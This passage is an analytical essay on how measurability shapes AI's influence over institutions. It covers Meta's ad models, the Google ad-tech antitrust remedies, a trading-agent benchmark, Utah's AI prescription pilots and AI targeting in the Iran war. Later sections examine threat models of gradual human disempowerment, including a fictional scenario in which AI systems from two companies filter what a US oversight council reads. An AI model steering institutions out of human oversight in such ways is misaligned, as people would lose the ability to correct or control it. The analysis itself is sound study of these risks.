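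Meta launched a second system, the Adaptive Ranking Model, on Instagram at the end of that year. It has to choose an advertisement in about a tenth of a second, using a model with around a trillion adjustable values. It analyses the user once and reuses the result for every advertisement it considers, whereas older models processed each pairing of a user and an advertisement separately. Meta reports 3% more conversions and a 5% higher click rate among the users the system targeted.

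If the number of showings stayed the same, those two figures mean that the average click became about 2% less likely to lead to a conversion (1.03 / 1.05 ≈ 0.98). Advertisers still got more of both, but the drop illustrates why an advertiser who wants sales shouldn't judge the system by clicks. Meta also doesn't explain what it compared the new models with, so outsiders can't check the gains.

Small percentage gains are worth a lot at Meta's scale. Meta (2026) reported advertising revenue of $59.4 billion for the second quarter of 2026, so an extra 3% would be about $1.8 billion in three months. Revenue rose 27% from a year earlier, all of it explained by Meta showing 14% more advertisements and charging 12% more for each (1.14 × 1.12 ≈ 1.28). Better predictions could have contributed to both increases, but so could more users, more advertisements per user or a stronger economy.

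The auction example shows how the platform can collect most of the benefit from better predictions. Suppose better targeting makes every click 5% more likely to produce a sale, and A and B both raise their bids by 5%. B's thousand showings are worth $25.20 to it instead of $24, but B has to beat $21 instead of $20, so $1 of the extra $1.20 goes to the platform. This happens because each advertiser is bidding against others whose advertisements have improved just as much.

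Meta is spending heavily to keep improving. In the same quarter, its costs rose 55% and its operating income fell 8%. Without $2.4 billion in legal charges and $1.2 billion in severance pay, operating income would have risen about 9%, still far less than revenue did. Capital spending was $31 billion, and free cash flow dropped from $8.5 billion to $0.8 billion. Much of this spending goes to projects other than advertising. But few competitors have an advertising business that could fund similar spending, which makes Meta's lead harder to copy.

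### Counting sales that would have happened anyway

A platform typically credits an advertisement with a sale if the buyer saw or clicked on it beforehand. Some of those buyers would have bought the product anyway.

Suppose a shop spends $200,000 to show an advertisement to a million people, and 20,000 of them buy something. The platform can report 20,000 conversions at a cost of $10 each. But the shop didn't show the advertisement to a similar group of a million people, and 18,000 of them bought something. So the campaign caused about 2,000 sales, at a cost of $100 each.

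PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, describes how the hardware chain Ace's advertising network can automatically change an advertisement when rain or snow is coming. A snowstorm triggers the advertisement and also makes people buy shovels, so a simple count of sales credits the advertisement with purchases the storm caused. Ace also offers to measure campaigns against a control group, which removes this error. In November 2025, the IAB, the advertising industry's trade body, issued guidelines that rank measurement methods by how well they identify cause and effect, with experiments at the top and platforms' own reported figures at the bottom.

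Automated bidding can make the error larger, because the program looks for people who are likely to buy, whatever the reason. Consider a loyal customer and a newcomer:

| | Buys without the advertisement | Buys after seeing it | Bid based on counted sales | Bid based on caused sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal customer | 5.0% | 5.2% | $1.56 | $0.06 |
| Newcomer | 0.5% | 1.0% | $0.30 | $0.15 |

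At $30 a sale, a program trained on counted sales pays five times as much to advertise to the loyal customer as to the newcomer, while a program trained on sales the ads caused would pay more for the newcomer. The first program will report far more conversions, which benefits the platform and may also please a marketing manager who has to defend her budget.

A platform could train its bidding on experiments instead of counted conversions, but sales are so noisy, as Lewis and Rao measured, that the experiments would need huge numbers of people. Counting conversions costs little and gives results within days, and the seller of the advertising usually does the counting.

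The seller can also change how the unit is counted. From 17 February 2027, two of Google's tools for publishers will count a display advertisement when it starts to appear on the screen instead of when it starts to download. The new rule is more accurate and follows industry guidance from 2017. But reported numbers will fall by an amount Google has not estimated, and publishers with contracts based on the old count will have to adjust.

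### The case against Google

A trial examined Google's power in one part of advertising, so there is better evidence than usual about where that power came from. The case concerns open-web display advertising, the banners on news sites, recipe pages and other independent websites. Three kinds of tool connect publishers with advertisers. Publishers manage their ad space with an ad server (Google's is DFP), exchanges auction the space (Google's is AdX), and advertisers use buying tools such as Google Ads.

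On 17 April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges, and had unlawfully tied its products in the two markets together. She dismissed a third claim, about advertiser networks. EconoTimes' *U.S. Judge Rejects Google AdX Sale, Orders Access for Rivals* (2026) reports from her opinion that Google's exchange, AdX, kept 20% of the money that passed through it for more than a decade, and that by one estimate Google's ad server had 91% of the worldwide market in 2022.

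The tie worked because AdX was the main route to advertisers who bought through Google Ads, and a publisher needed DFP to get AdX's bids in real time. A publisher that used another company's ad server would have lost some of its best customers.

Google also used its ad server to favour its exchange, AdX. Under "first look", AdX could buy a space before other exchanges could bid. If the publisher's minimum was $2.00 and a buyer on AdX offered $2.20, that buyer got the space, even if someone on another exchange would have paid $4.00. Under "last look", AdX could see the best bid from elsewhere before making its own. A buyer on AdX willing to pay $3.50 could then beat a rival's $3.00 with $3.01.

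A rival exchange might have predicted much better than Google and still lost most of these auctions. In the first, it would never have been asked for a bid, and in the second, Google would have learned from its good prediction how much the space was worth. Every exchange could count bids and clicks, but Google's rivals lacked equal access to the auction, which Google could grant or deny because of its position in the ad server market.

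Measurement still made the position stronger. A company that wins more auctions sees more clicks and can predict better next time, so excluding rivals can eventually give it a real lead in skill. To outsiders, it would look as though the company had earned that lead through better AI.

A company can also use bidding software to shut out rivals. Index Exchange, a competitor that is suing Google, says that in a 2017 programme called Project Poirot, Google used one of its buying tools to cut bids on other exchanges by up to 90% while bidding the full price on AdX. The European Commission described the same programme when it fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025. An advertiser who lets a program set the bids may struggle to notice that the program bids more on its owner's exchange.

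### Why the court left the exchange with Google

The US Justice Department and 17 states asked the court to make Google sell AdX, publish the code that makes DFP's final choice of advertisement, and possibly sell the rest of DFP later. On 2 September 2026, Brinkema rejected all three requests in a two-page order. PPC Land (2026) called this the end of the most consequential attempt to break up a technology company since the Microsoft case of the late 1990s. Brinkema did accept most of the two sides' proposals for changes to Google's conduct.

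In her 106-page opinion, made public on 16 September, she wrote that a sale was "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. She saw no obvious buyer, and she thought that appeals could delay any relief for years and that disruption might hurt small publishers who use DFP for free. Another of her reasons for not forcing Google to sell was that AI might transform the industry before a long break-up was finished, although she accepted that AI had changed this market less than it had changed search.

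Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, finds this too generous. The government had shown that when Google phased out a practice customers objected to, it tended to find another that also gave it an advantage. Montoya adds that possible buyers did testify, and that no serious buyer would commit to buying the business before examining it.

Google must instead connect AdX and DFP with Prebid, free software that publishers use to collect bids from several exchanges at once. AdX must also send real-time bids to rival ad servers. The Department of Justice (2026) says the order also bans bidding that favours Google's own products and requires Google to share data with customers and competitors. The rules will apply worldwide for six years, overseen by an independent monitor.

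None of this was in force by early October. *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the two sides filed a 41-page draft judgment on 2 October, with their rival wordings side by side in brackets. They disagreed about deadlines, data and the monitor's powers, and the judge had yet to sign it. The draft leaves out search, social media, mobile apps and most video, so it wouldn't affect the auctions on Facebook or Instagram.

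The court has in effect tried to make Google share the score while letting it keep the auction. This could work well against crude practices like last look, because a monitor can check whether AdX receives other exchanges' bids early. A small bias in a prediction, like the 1.7% in the first example, will be harder to detect among billions of auctions. The monitor would need Google's data and enough expertise to work out what an unbiased prediction would have been.

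The market may be getting less important. TechSpot puts Google's revenue from this business at $30 billion in 2025, about 8% of its parent company's total. Income from advertisements on other companies' websites fell 4% in early 2026 as people visited those sites less. Google may have little power over the number of visits, even if it controls most of the advertising market.

### Whether AI can pick stocks

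A trader's profit seems a better score than a click because making money is what the trader wants, but luck affects profit a lot. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, November 2026) tested how much of the profit made by language-model trading agents comes from skill. "Alpha" is the part of a return that comes from picking the right investments, and "beta" is the part that comes from exposure to the market.

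Wang's benchmark, rta-bench-1, replays three periods on the US stock market: the falling market of 2022, the crash and recovery of 2020, and the rising market of January to November 2026. Each agent starts with $100,000 and may hold shares in up to ten of 56 large companies. After every fifth trading day, it receives prices, indicators and news, and replies with its orders. A simulator carries them out at the next morning's prices and charges realistic costs.

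The 91 runs covered six models from four companies. Two runs of the same model that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The gap between the best and worst models in 2026 was only 8.7 points, so a ranking based on one run per model would have depended heavily on luck.

To separate skill from exposure, Wang fitted the daily returns to the equation

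*r* = α + β₁ × market + β₂ × size + β₃ × growth + β₄ × momentum + error

where *r* is the agent's return above that of cash. The four factors are the returns from holding shares in general, smaller companies, growth companies and recent winners. If the market beats cash by 10% and an agent has a β₁ of 0.8, it should gain 8% without choosing anything well. If it gained 9% and had no other exposures, its alpha would be 1%.

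None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. In the median run, exposure to the four factors accounted for 78% of the return. Wang also compared each decision with the same decision on a random stock from the same industry on the same day. The agents ranked at the 54th percentile on average, compared with the 50th expected by chance. A simple trend-following rule made more money than any of the agents.

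The agents bought shares with good news, but this didn't help. The news score was almost unrelated to how a stock did over the next five days, and two models that Wang tested without headlines earned just as much. Within an hour of a headline's publication, trading on it no longer earned a measurable profit.

### Why other tests found profits

Many published trading agents have beaten the market in tests. Wang gives several reasons why an agent can do this without skill.

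One problem is that the agent may see news too early. If a company reports good results five minutes after trading ends, a test that matches news to prices by date lets the agent buy at a price set before the announcement. Wang tested a simple rule of betting on companies after good news and against them after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when the test matched news to prices by date, but lost 0.07% when the test released each headline at the minute it was published.

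A model may also remember what happened. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, how particular stocks had moved during short periods of 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. Its guesses were much less accurate for dates after its training ended.

The choice of stocks also matters. The 56 companies in rta-bench-1 are large today, which means they did well in the past. Buying equal amounts of all of them at the start of 2020 would have returned 40% that year, compared with 17% for a fund that follows the S&P 500 index, so an agent that bought at random from this list would have looked skilled.

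Two other benchmarks avoid some of these problems but produce less data. StockBench uses only the months after a model's training ended, so the model can't remember them. LiveTradeBench had agents trade in real time for 50 days, which rules out any leak of future data, but nobody can repeat those days with a new model. Among the leaderboard entries that Wang started from, the typical 95% confidence interval for a run's Sharpe ratio was 3.9 wide. An agent with a measured ratio of 1, which would be good for an investor, might have a true ratio anywhere from about −1 to 3.

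Wang's six models were small or mid-sized, and newer models had surpassed some of them by the time of publication. They were also general-purpose models working from a prompt, not systems trained for years on market data. The results are good evidence against letting an ordinary chatbot manage savings, but weaker evidence about what a specialised firm can do.

The agents did follow instructions well. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% of its money in cash during uncertain markets, its share in stocks fell by about 30 percentage points in all six comparisons, and its worst loss from a peak shrank by 9.4 points. Such an agent could therefore carry out a good strategy for an investor who already has one, but other investors would gain little from it.

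### Many small bets

In 1989 the finance researcher Richard Grinold proposed a rule that helps explain why some kinds of trading suit AI much better than others:

information ratio ≈ skill per bet × √(number of independent bets)

The information ratio is the Sharpe ratio measured against a benchmark instead of cash. Skill per bet is the correlation between the trader's forecasts and what happens, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

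The square root appears for the same reason as in the sample-size calculation. The gain from skill grows in proportion to the number of bets, but the variation from luck grows only with the square root of that number.

If every bet either wins or loses, a skill of 0.02 means being right 51% of the time. An investor who makes 100 such bets a year has a ratio of 0.2. She will fall short of her benchmark in about 42 years out of 100, and she would need a century of results to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance. A firm that makes 250,000 bets a year with the same skill has a ratio of 10. It would almost never have a losing year, and it would reach the threshold in about ten trading days.

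The second firm can also improve much faster than the investor, who may not learn whether her first forecasting method works before she retires. If the firm tries a new method, it will know within weeks whether it works, and can then try another.

Market making comes closest to the second case. A market maker offers to buy and sell the same thing at slightly different prices, perhaps $99.99 and $100.01, and earns two cents when it does both. It loses money when it buys just before the price falls. A program that can predict the next few seconds even slightly better than chance can adjust its offers to avoid some of those losses, and its predictions can be checked almost immediately.

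The rule also helps to interpret Wang's results. The 2026 period had about 43 decision days. Even if each produced ten independent bets, an agent with a skill of 0.02 would have an expected ratio of 0.02 × √430, or about 0.4, well below the 2 or so needed for significance. The agent would need nearly five times as much skill to have an even chance of reaching significance. So the absence of significant alpha in a single run is compatible with a little real skill.

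Independence is the hardest condition to meet. If every pair of bets has a correlation ρ, then *N* bets are worth only

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.001, the 250,000 bets count for about 1,000, and the ratio drops from 10 to 0.6. The investor's 100 bets barely suffer and still count for 91. A fast trader whose positions all lose when the market falls has therefore made far fewer bets than it seems, so market makers work hard to balance what they buy against what they sell.

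Trading costs also limit who can use the rule. A large company's shares might typically move 4% in a week, relative to the market. A skill of 0.02 is then worth about 0.08% per bet, but buying and later selling costs at least 0.10% in Wang's simulation, so the bet loses money. Holding for longer makes the costs matter less but leaves time for fewer bets. Over a few seconds, the price moves much less, so someone who pays ordinary costs can't make a profit. A market maker collects the difference between buying and selling prices instead of paying it, but needs fast connections, capital and access to exchanges, which a better model doesn't provide.

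### What a record year can show

Citadel Securities, Jane Street and Hudson River Trading are well-known firms that do this kind of trading. Their revenue is an imperfect measure of the power of AI because it also depends on how volatile markets are. A market maker earns roughly the number of trades multiplied by the profit on each. When prices swing widely, people trade more, and market makers charge more for the extra risk.

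Suppose a firm's trading volume rises by 30% in a turbulent year and its usual profit per trade by 20%. Its revenue would rise by 56% (1.3 × 1.2 = 1.56) even if the firm had changed nothing. If revenue rose by 70%, about 9% would be left to explain (1.70 / 1.56 ≈ 1.09). Better models might explain it, but so might more capital, new markets or a competitor's failure. Comparing firms in the same year removes the effect of the volatility they share, but not the effect of working in different markets.

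The firms could find out more precisely by running an old model and a new one side by side on randomly chosen trades. They have good reason to keep the results secret, since the results could show a rival which methods are worth copying.

Quantitative funds, which use statistical models to choose investments to hold for days or months, are even harder to judge. They make fewer independent bets, so a single good year is weak evidence of how good their models are. A fund that uses very sophisticated AI and earns 15% in a year when shares also rise by 15% has only matched an index fund, which charges very low fees.

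### Who keeps the score

Advertising platforms and traders differ most in who produces the number they are judged by.

| | Advertising platform | Trading firm |
|---|---|---|
| Who produces the score | The platform, which runs the auction and counts conversions | The market, through prices that other traders also see |
| How noisy it is | Precise for clicks in bulk, poor for sales the advertisement caused | Precise over many fast trades, very poor for a few long investments |
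| What rivals do | Advertisers bid more, but can't get the platform's data | Traders copy a profitable pattern until it stops paying |

An advertiser can mistake a loss for a profit for longer than a trading firm can, because the platform's report is often the advertiser's only figure. This gives the platform a kind of power that the trading firm lacks. A bank cuts the budget of a trading program that loses money, but a shop may keep increasing the budget of a campaign that mostly reaches people who would have bought anyway.

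Rivals also respond differently in the two markets, so Meta can keep a lead with the same kind of AI that many trading firms need just to keep up. If a program discovers that a stock tends to rise on Tuesday afternoons, other traders can find the pattern in the same public prices and buy on Tuesday morning, and the rise disappears. Instagram users don't try to profit from Meta's predictions about them, so a good prediction can stay accurate until their tastes change. A competitor would also need data on the same users' activity to make that prediction.

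In finance, control over institutions also tends to come with the activity that is harder to score. A market maker may trade a company's shares thousands of times a day but end the day owning almost none, so it has next to no say at the shareholders' meeting. An investor who holds 10% of the company for ten years can help replace the chief executive, even though it may never be clear whether she is good at picking companies.

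## In what order control over institutions might shift

In advertising and finance, control depended at least as much on who ran the auction or owned the shares as on who predicted best. If step 4 of the argument is right, control across all institutions should shift first where a machine can judge a decision within seconds, and last where people still disagree about the decision decades later.

| Place | Kind of work | What a machine could score | Why it belongs there |
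|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automated markets and software operations | Profit per trade, whether a service is running | Results within seconds and a huge number of attempts |
| 2 | Insurance claims, credit and tax administration | Fraud found, loans repaid, extra tax collected | Many similar cases, but results take months or years |
| 3 | Research | Whether an experiment worked or a proof is valid | Single steps are often quick to check, but a question's worth may take years to show |
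| 4 | Senior management | Profit, share price | Few decisions, slow results and many other causes |
| 5 | Courts and politics | Successful appeals, votes | People disagree about what counts as success |

This order follows from the earlier steps, assuming they hold equally well everywhere, but nobody has observed it. It predicts the sequence of shifts but not their dates. Executives' low score on the RL Feasibility Index fits their place near the bottom, but the index is also a prediction.

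The case for placing credit and insurance claims second is weaker than it looks. A bank learns whether its borrowers repay, but never whether the applicants it rejected would have. An insurer that wrongly rejects a claim saves money unless the customer appeals. An AI could therefore do very well on repayment rates and claim costs while treating many people badly.

### Skill and permission

Suppose AI becomes good enough to perform some function in year *s*, and the people in charge let it decide *d* years later. Control then shifts in year

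*T* = *s* + *d*

Step 4 works if the delay *d* is about the same everywhere. But AI might be good enough to approve garden sheds in 2028 and to write a minister's negotiating brief in 2032. If the council takes ten years to change its planning rules and the minister relies on AI-written briefs immediately, control over the brief shifts six years before control over shed approvals, even though sheds are much easier to judge.

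If skill dates and delays are unrelated, the correlation between the date when AI is skilled enough and the date when control shifts is

σₛ / √(σₛ² + σ_d²)

where σₛ and σ_d are the standard deviations of *s* and *d* across functions. If both are five years, the correlation is 0.71. If delays vary by 15 years, it falls to 0.32, and knowing when AI masters a function says little about when it will control it. In practice the two are probably related, because officials are likely to let AI decide sooner where they can check that it decides well. That would bring the real order closer to the predicted one.

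Four rival explanations of the order each involve either when AI becomes able to do an institution's work or how long the institution then takes to hand over control. Law and competition affect that delay. Automated AI research could shorten the gaps between the dates when AI gains different skills. Institutions can also bring forward the date when AI can do their work by changing the work so that a machine can score it.

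### Law and liability

An AI can make a decision only if the law allows it and somebody is willing to take responsibility for its mistakes. On this view, people keep control of an easily scored function for as long as a statute requires an official's judgement, while a function that is hard to score can pass to AI early if no law covers it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, provides some of the best evidence for this rule. They examined about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as estimating the risk that a defendant will reoffend or that a parent will mistreat a child. Most still rely on decades-old methods with a few hand-picked inputs. Institutions gave authority to simple formulas they could understand, even though far more powerful models existed.

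Caution has been justified in medicine. A tool from the health software company Epic seemed accurate at predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, when the company tested it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly predicting what doctors already suspected. Governments can also take control back, even in markets, which come first in the predicted order. After automated trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices, regulators introduced new curbs such as automatic pauses in trading.

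Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. Electric power did little to raise measurable productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. An AI agent may need less redesign than an electric motor, since it can use the same email and software as the employee it replaces. But it still has to learn a lot that nobody in the organisation has written down, and each organisation may have to teach it separately.

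The rule's main weakness is that an official can have formal authority without real authority. An official who signs whatever the AI recommends still meets every legal requirement.

### Competitive pressure

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose out to those that give AI more authority. They also expect governments to face the same pressure in defence, economic planning and diplomacy.

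A careful institution can lose to a faster one even when it makes better decisions. Suppose one lender lets an AI approve loans in a minute, while a rival takes three days to have a person review each application. The safest borrowers have other offers and won't wait. The careful lender is left with applicants other lenders rejected, so its losses rise and it appears to be worse at judging loans.

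If competition sets the order, AI gains control early in war, trading and election campaigns, where hesitating puts a side at a disadvantage. Diplomacy could also come early, even though it is among the hardest kinds of work to score. Courts and tax authorities come late because people can't switch to a faster competitor when they need a divorce or owe tax.

Institutions that delegate badly also lose out to competitors, but only once the results are in. In trading, that takes days at most, so competition and ease of scoring lead to much the same order. In diplomacy or corporate strategy, every rival might adopt the same bad adviser and not discover the mistake for ten years. By then they may be unable to go back because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, firms and workers stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect AI to take it over.

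### AI research first

80,000 Hours and others think automating AI research could matter more than automating all other functions, because it would improve every other skill, including those that are hard to score. Suppose that at today's pace AI would need two years of research before it could run a claims department and 20 before it could run a ministry. If automated research goes ten times as fast, the gap between them shrinks from 18 years to less than two. AI would then take over AI research first, partly because so much of it is code, and nearly all other functions would follow close together.

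In a fictional scenario by 80,000 Hours, a company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029, and the US government soon puts it on a council that oversees all American AI development. By 2035, systems from Apex and another AI company draft most of the council's proposals, evaluate its options and filter what its members read. The two companies' executives get their way through thousands of small nudges. Control over national policy shifts in a few years, even though no one has found a good way to score policy.

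However, faster research only brings together the dates at which AI masters different skills, and institutions might still take very different lengths of time to let AI decide. In a survey that 80,000 Hours cites, leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but a 50% chance that all occupations would be automated only by 2116. The survey predates the advances of 2026, and differences in wording may explain much of the gap. Still, a judge probably wouldn't hand over her court as soon as an AI passed some test. Control over all institutions would have to shift at the same time only if the leading AI could bypass the people in charge.

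Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) compares three possible sequences. In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI changes little until a breakthrough suddenly produces systems far beyond human ability. In a "turbocharged economy", AI first speeds up many industries and scientific fields, which creates enormous fortunes and puts many people out of work. In "epistemics first", AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate.

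Forethought, a research organisation, doubts that people should plan only for the silent explosion, because technology rarely advances in huge jumps and present AI already seems close to what some large changes would require. Forethought lists several things that could affect the order, including technical requirements, investment, the speed of adoption and deliberate effort by funders. The list doesn't include ease of scoring, though it would affect how soon developers meet the technical requirements.

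The epistemics-first sequence is the hardest to reconcile with step 4. A minister who asks an AI what has happened, what her options are and how voters would react gives it some influence over politics, which the predicted order puts last. This can happen without any change in the law, even if nobody can score the advice. Forethought suspects that changes of this kind will come before anything like superintelligent agents, but it is more confident that the order matters than about what the order will be. It also thinks people could change the order by investing in some technologies before others.

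### Institutions that change to fit the score

Work that is hard to score today may become easier to score. Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute treats AI as a social technology like markets and bureaucracies, all of which manage large societies through simplified descriptions such as prices and census categories. What these descriptions leave out can determine who gains.

In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into grades so that buyers across the country could order it without inspecting it. Grading helped trade, but it helped the owners of the grain warehouses most. If the top grade allowed up to 2% dirt, an owner could buy three loads with 1% dirt and a cheap one with 5%, mix them to get exactly 2%, and sell all four at the top price. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to campaign against a system that seemed purely technical.

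Grain became easy to score because somebody wanted a national market in it. AI may therefore gain control first where a powerful organisation gains from scoring people who are too weak to object. Its control would reach warehouse workers and benefit claimants before executives and ministers. Executives also come late when the order is based on ease of measurement, because their results are slow and noisy, but here the reason is that they choose the measures.

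Managers have already begun to measure work that seems hard to measure. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, a senior Pentagon official wants employees to use AI agents to check proposed actions against the national defence strategy. An agent could score every proposal for consistency with the strategy in seconds, but the score wouldn't measure whether the strategy itself was good.

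The essay gives reasons to doubt that control over institutions can shift entirely to AI. In the 1930s the Work Projects Administration, an American employment programme, had to choose between stimulating the economy and helping the unemployed immediately. A calculation can settle such a choice only after someone decides how much each goal is worth, and whoever decides that has made the political decision. Measuring subordinates doesn't guarantee control over them either. Chinese leaders have judged provincial officials by economic growth, and the officials have learned to manipulate the figures. If leaders rely on AI-written reports instead, officials can have their staff write documents that make the AI's report more flattering.

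### Feedback between economy, culture and state

All these rules treat each institution separately. Kulveit and colleagues argue that when people lose influence over one institution, they become more likely to lose influence over the others, even if no AI seeks power and each system does what its owner asks.

They see two things that keep institutions working in people's interests, which are deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting, and institutions' need for people. Workers earn about 60% of American national income and consumers account for about 70% of spending, so companies mostly make things people want. Governments need citizens to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Ideas that badly harm the people who hold them have tended to die out with those people. As AI replaces workers, officials, writers and even audiences, institutions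 lose these reasons to serve human interests.

The losses then reinforce one another. Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying and on persuading the public to welcome it. A government that depends on taxes from AI companies, as some governments depend on oil revenue, has less reason to listen to voters or educate them. It can also use AI to influence what people read and to break up protests. Attempts to repair one system may weaken another. For example, state support for people who have lost their jobs protects their incomes but makes them rely on the government just when it has less need of them.

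A simple sum shows how much depends on the strength of this feedback. Suppose automation costs people 10 points of influence over the economy, and every point they lose leads to a further loss of *g* points by way of culture and the state. If *g* is between −1 and 1, the total loss is

10 + 10*g* + 10*g*² + … = 10 / (1 − *g*)

If *g* is 0.5, people lose 20 points and the process stops. If *g* is 1 or more, it continues until they have nothing left to lose. If people respond to each loss by winning some influence back, so that *g* is −0.5, they lose only 6.7 points.

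Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People also interpret what is happening to them and organise to resist it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers struck in 2023 partly to demand protection from AI. The jobs now at risk include those of many skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the textile workers were.

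Jedlička also expects the order to differ between countries. The European Union has stricter AI laws and more social protection than the United States, while the Chinese Communist Party can control both the technology and what the public hears about it. Laws and technical standards chosen early may be hard to reverse, much as Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled the width of its railway tracks. The expectation of very advanced AI could also cause enough political upheaval to redirect its development before such AI exists, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

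The criticism is fair, but the examples are better evidence that people resist than that they succeed. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues do consider strikes and protests, and argue that AI will weaken both. Much therefore depends on whether people organise while employers and governments still need them. Even limited resistance could change the order in which control shifts, because doctors and judges are better placed to protect their decisions than call-centre workers, regardless of whose work a machine can score. Neither paper estimates anything like *g*.

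### Prescriptions in Utah

Since October 2026, an app from Nolla Health has been able to write first prescriptions for acne in Utah. Patients answer questions and scan their faces, and the app calculates an "acne severity score", according to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026). Doctors' oversight will loosen in three stages, according to *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (ABC News, 2026).

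| Stage | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two doctors approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every prescription afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A doctor reviews 10% each month, plus every side effect and every case the app refers to a person |

To advance, the app must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time and cause no serious harm, and the state must give written approval. In the final stage, the app in effect decides up to 90% of cases without a doctor looking at them.

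The thresholds are less demanding than they sound. If doctors agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. If none of 500 patients comes to serious harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 0.6%. Agreement also shows only that the app does what doctors would do. That is useful for safety, but it doesn't show whether patients' skin improves or whether the app could do better than doctors.

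Ease of scoring helps explain why Utah allowed this. The app works from photographs, treatment guidelines exist, and the state can count agreements. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the app may not treat anyone under 18, anyone who is pregnant, or anyone whose acne scores above 3.5 on a standard severity scale. It can prescribe only creams and other skin treatments, not pills. Ease of scoring doesn't explain these limits, since a 17-year-old's face, for example, is as easy to photograph as an adult's. They fit the office's stated principle that it is less willing to test AI where a mistake would do more harm or be harder to undo.

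The law also determines who is responsible for mistakes. A licensed doctor's name goes on every prescription, patients keep their right to sue, and the company must carry malpractice insurance or cover the losses itself. The state can end the agreement at any time, and a serious failure brings back full human review.

An earlier pilot shows that the counting itself can be disputed. An AI made by the company Doctronic renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a plan for doctors to review the first 250 patients in advance and the next 1,000 afterwards. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot. News From The States reports that the state refused because doctors were still approving every renewal. The Utah Department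 of Commerce (2026) described such agreements as controlled tests. In May the campaign group Public Citizen (2026) warned that such plans replace continuous human review with occasional review.

The state now requires 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before Doctronic can advance in that group. The requirement used to be 250 in total, so 240 renewals of blood pressure drugs and 10 of antidepressants might have been enough to advance in both. The evidence is still limited. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI generally agreed with doctors in the first five months, but the sample was small and the company's own doctors supplied the data.

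The Utah case therefore supports the view that law and liability decide which functions AI may take over. Measurement still matters, because a regulator that can count errors has a reason to relax its restrictions. Such a link between skill and permission would make the predicted order more accurate.

### Targets in Iran

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek reported in November, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. An army can easily count the targets it hits, but judging whether each was lawful and sensible takes up-to-date knowledge of who is there, and perhaps an investigation afterwards.

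The time people had to consider each target depends on how many teams were checking. Twenty teams working around the clock would have had about 29 minutes each per target, and five would have had about seven. Without knowing the number of teams, we can't tell from the pace who was in control.

One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek, press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Outlook India reported in September, in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that a human makes the final decision and that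 he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

These accounts leave several possibilities open. An AI might have proposed the school as a target, or failed to detect that its information was old. People might have chosen the target from the same old information. Or the system might have flagged a possible error that nobody had time to examine. Neither the strike nor Palantir's denial establishes whether AI was involved or at fault.

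The wider use of Maven fits competitive pressure better than Utah's caution. A mistaken air strike is among the hardest errors to undo, so if every institution followed Utah's principle, targeting would be among the last functions to get AI help. But an army that hesitates may lose the chance to strike first. Ease of scoring could also have played a part if commanders valued the number of targets hit. The law's role is harder to judge. A human may have approved every strike, which would satisfy a rule about formal authority. To find out who had real authority, an investigator would need to know how many proposed targets people rejected and whether they had any information that didn't come from the system.

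### A tax authority, function by function

A tax authority comes second in the predicted order, but it does several kinds of work. The table gives rough judgements of when control over each kind would shift under four of the rules.

| Function | Ease of scoring | Law and liability | Competition | Spread of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching tax returns with employers' records | Early | Middle | Late | Early |
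| Choosing whom to audit | Middle | Early | Early | Middle |
| Negotiating with large companies | Late | Late | Early | Late |
| Deciding who may pay late because of hardship | Late | Late | Late | Early |
| Advising ministers on tax law | Last | Early | Middle | Late |

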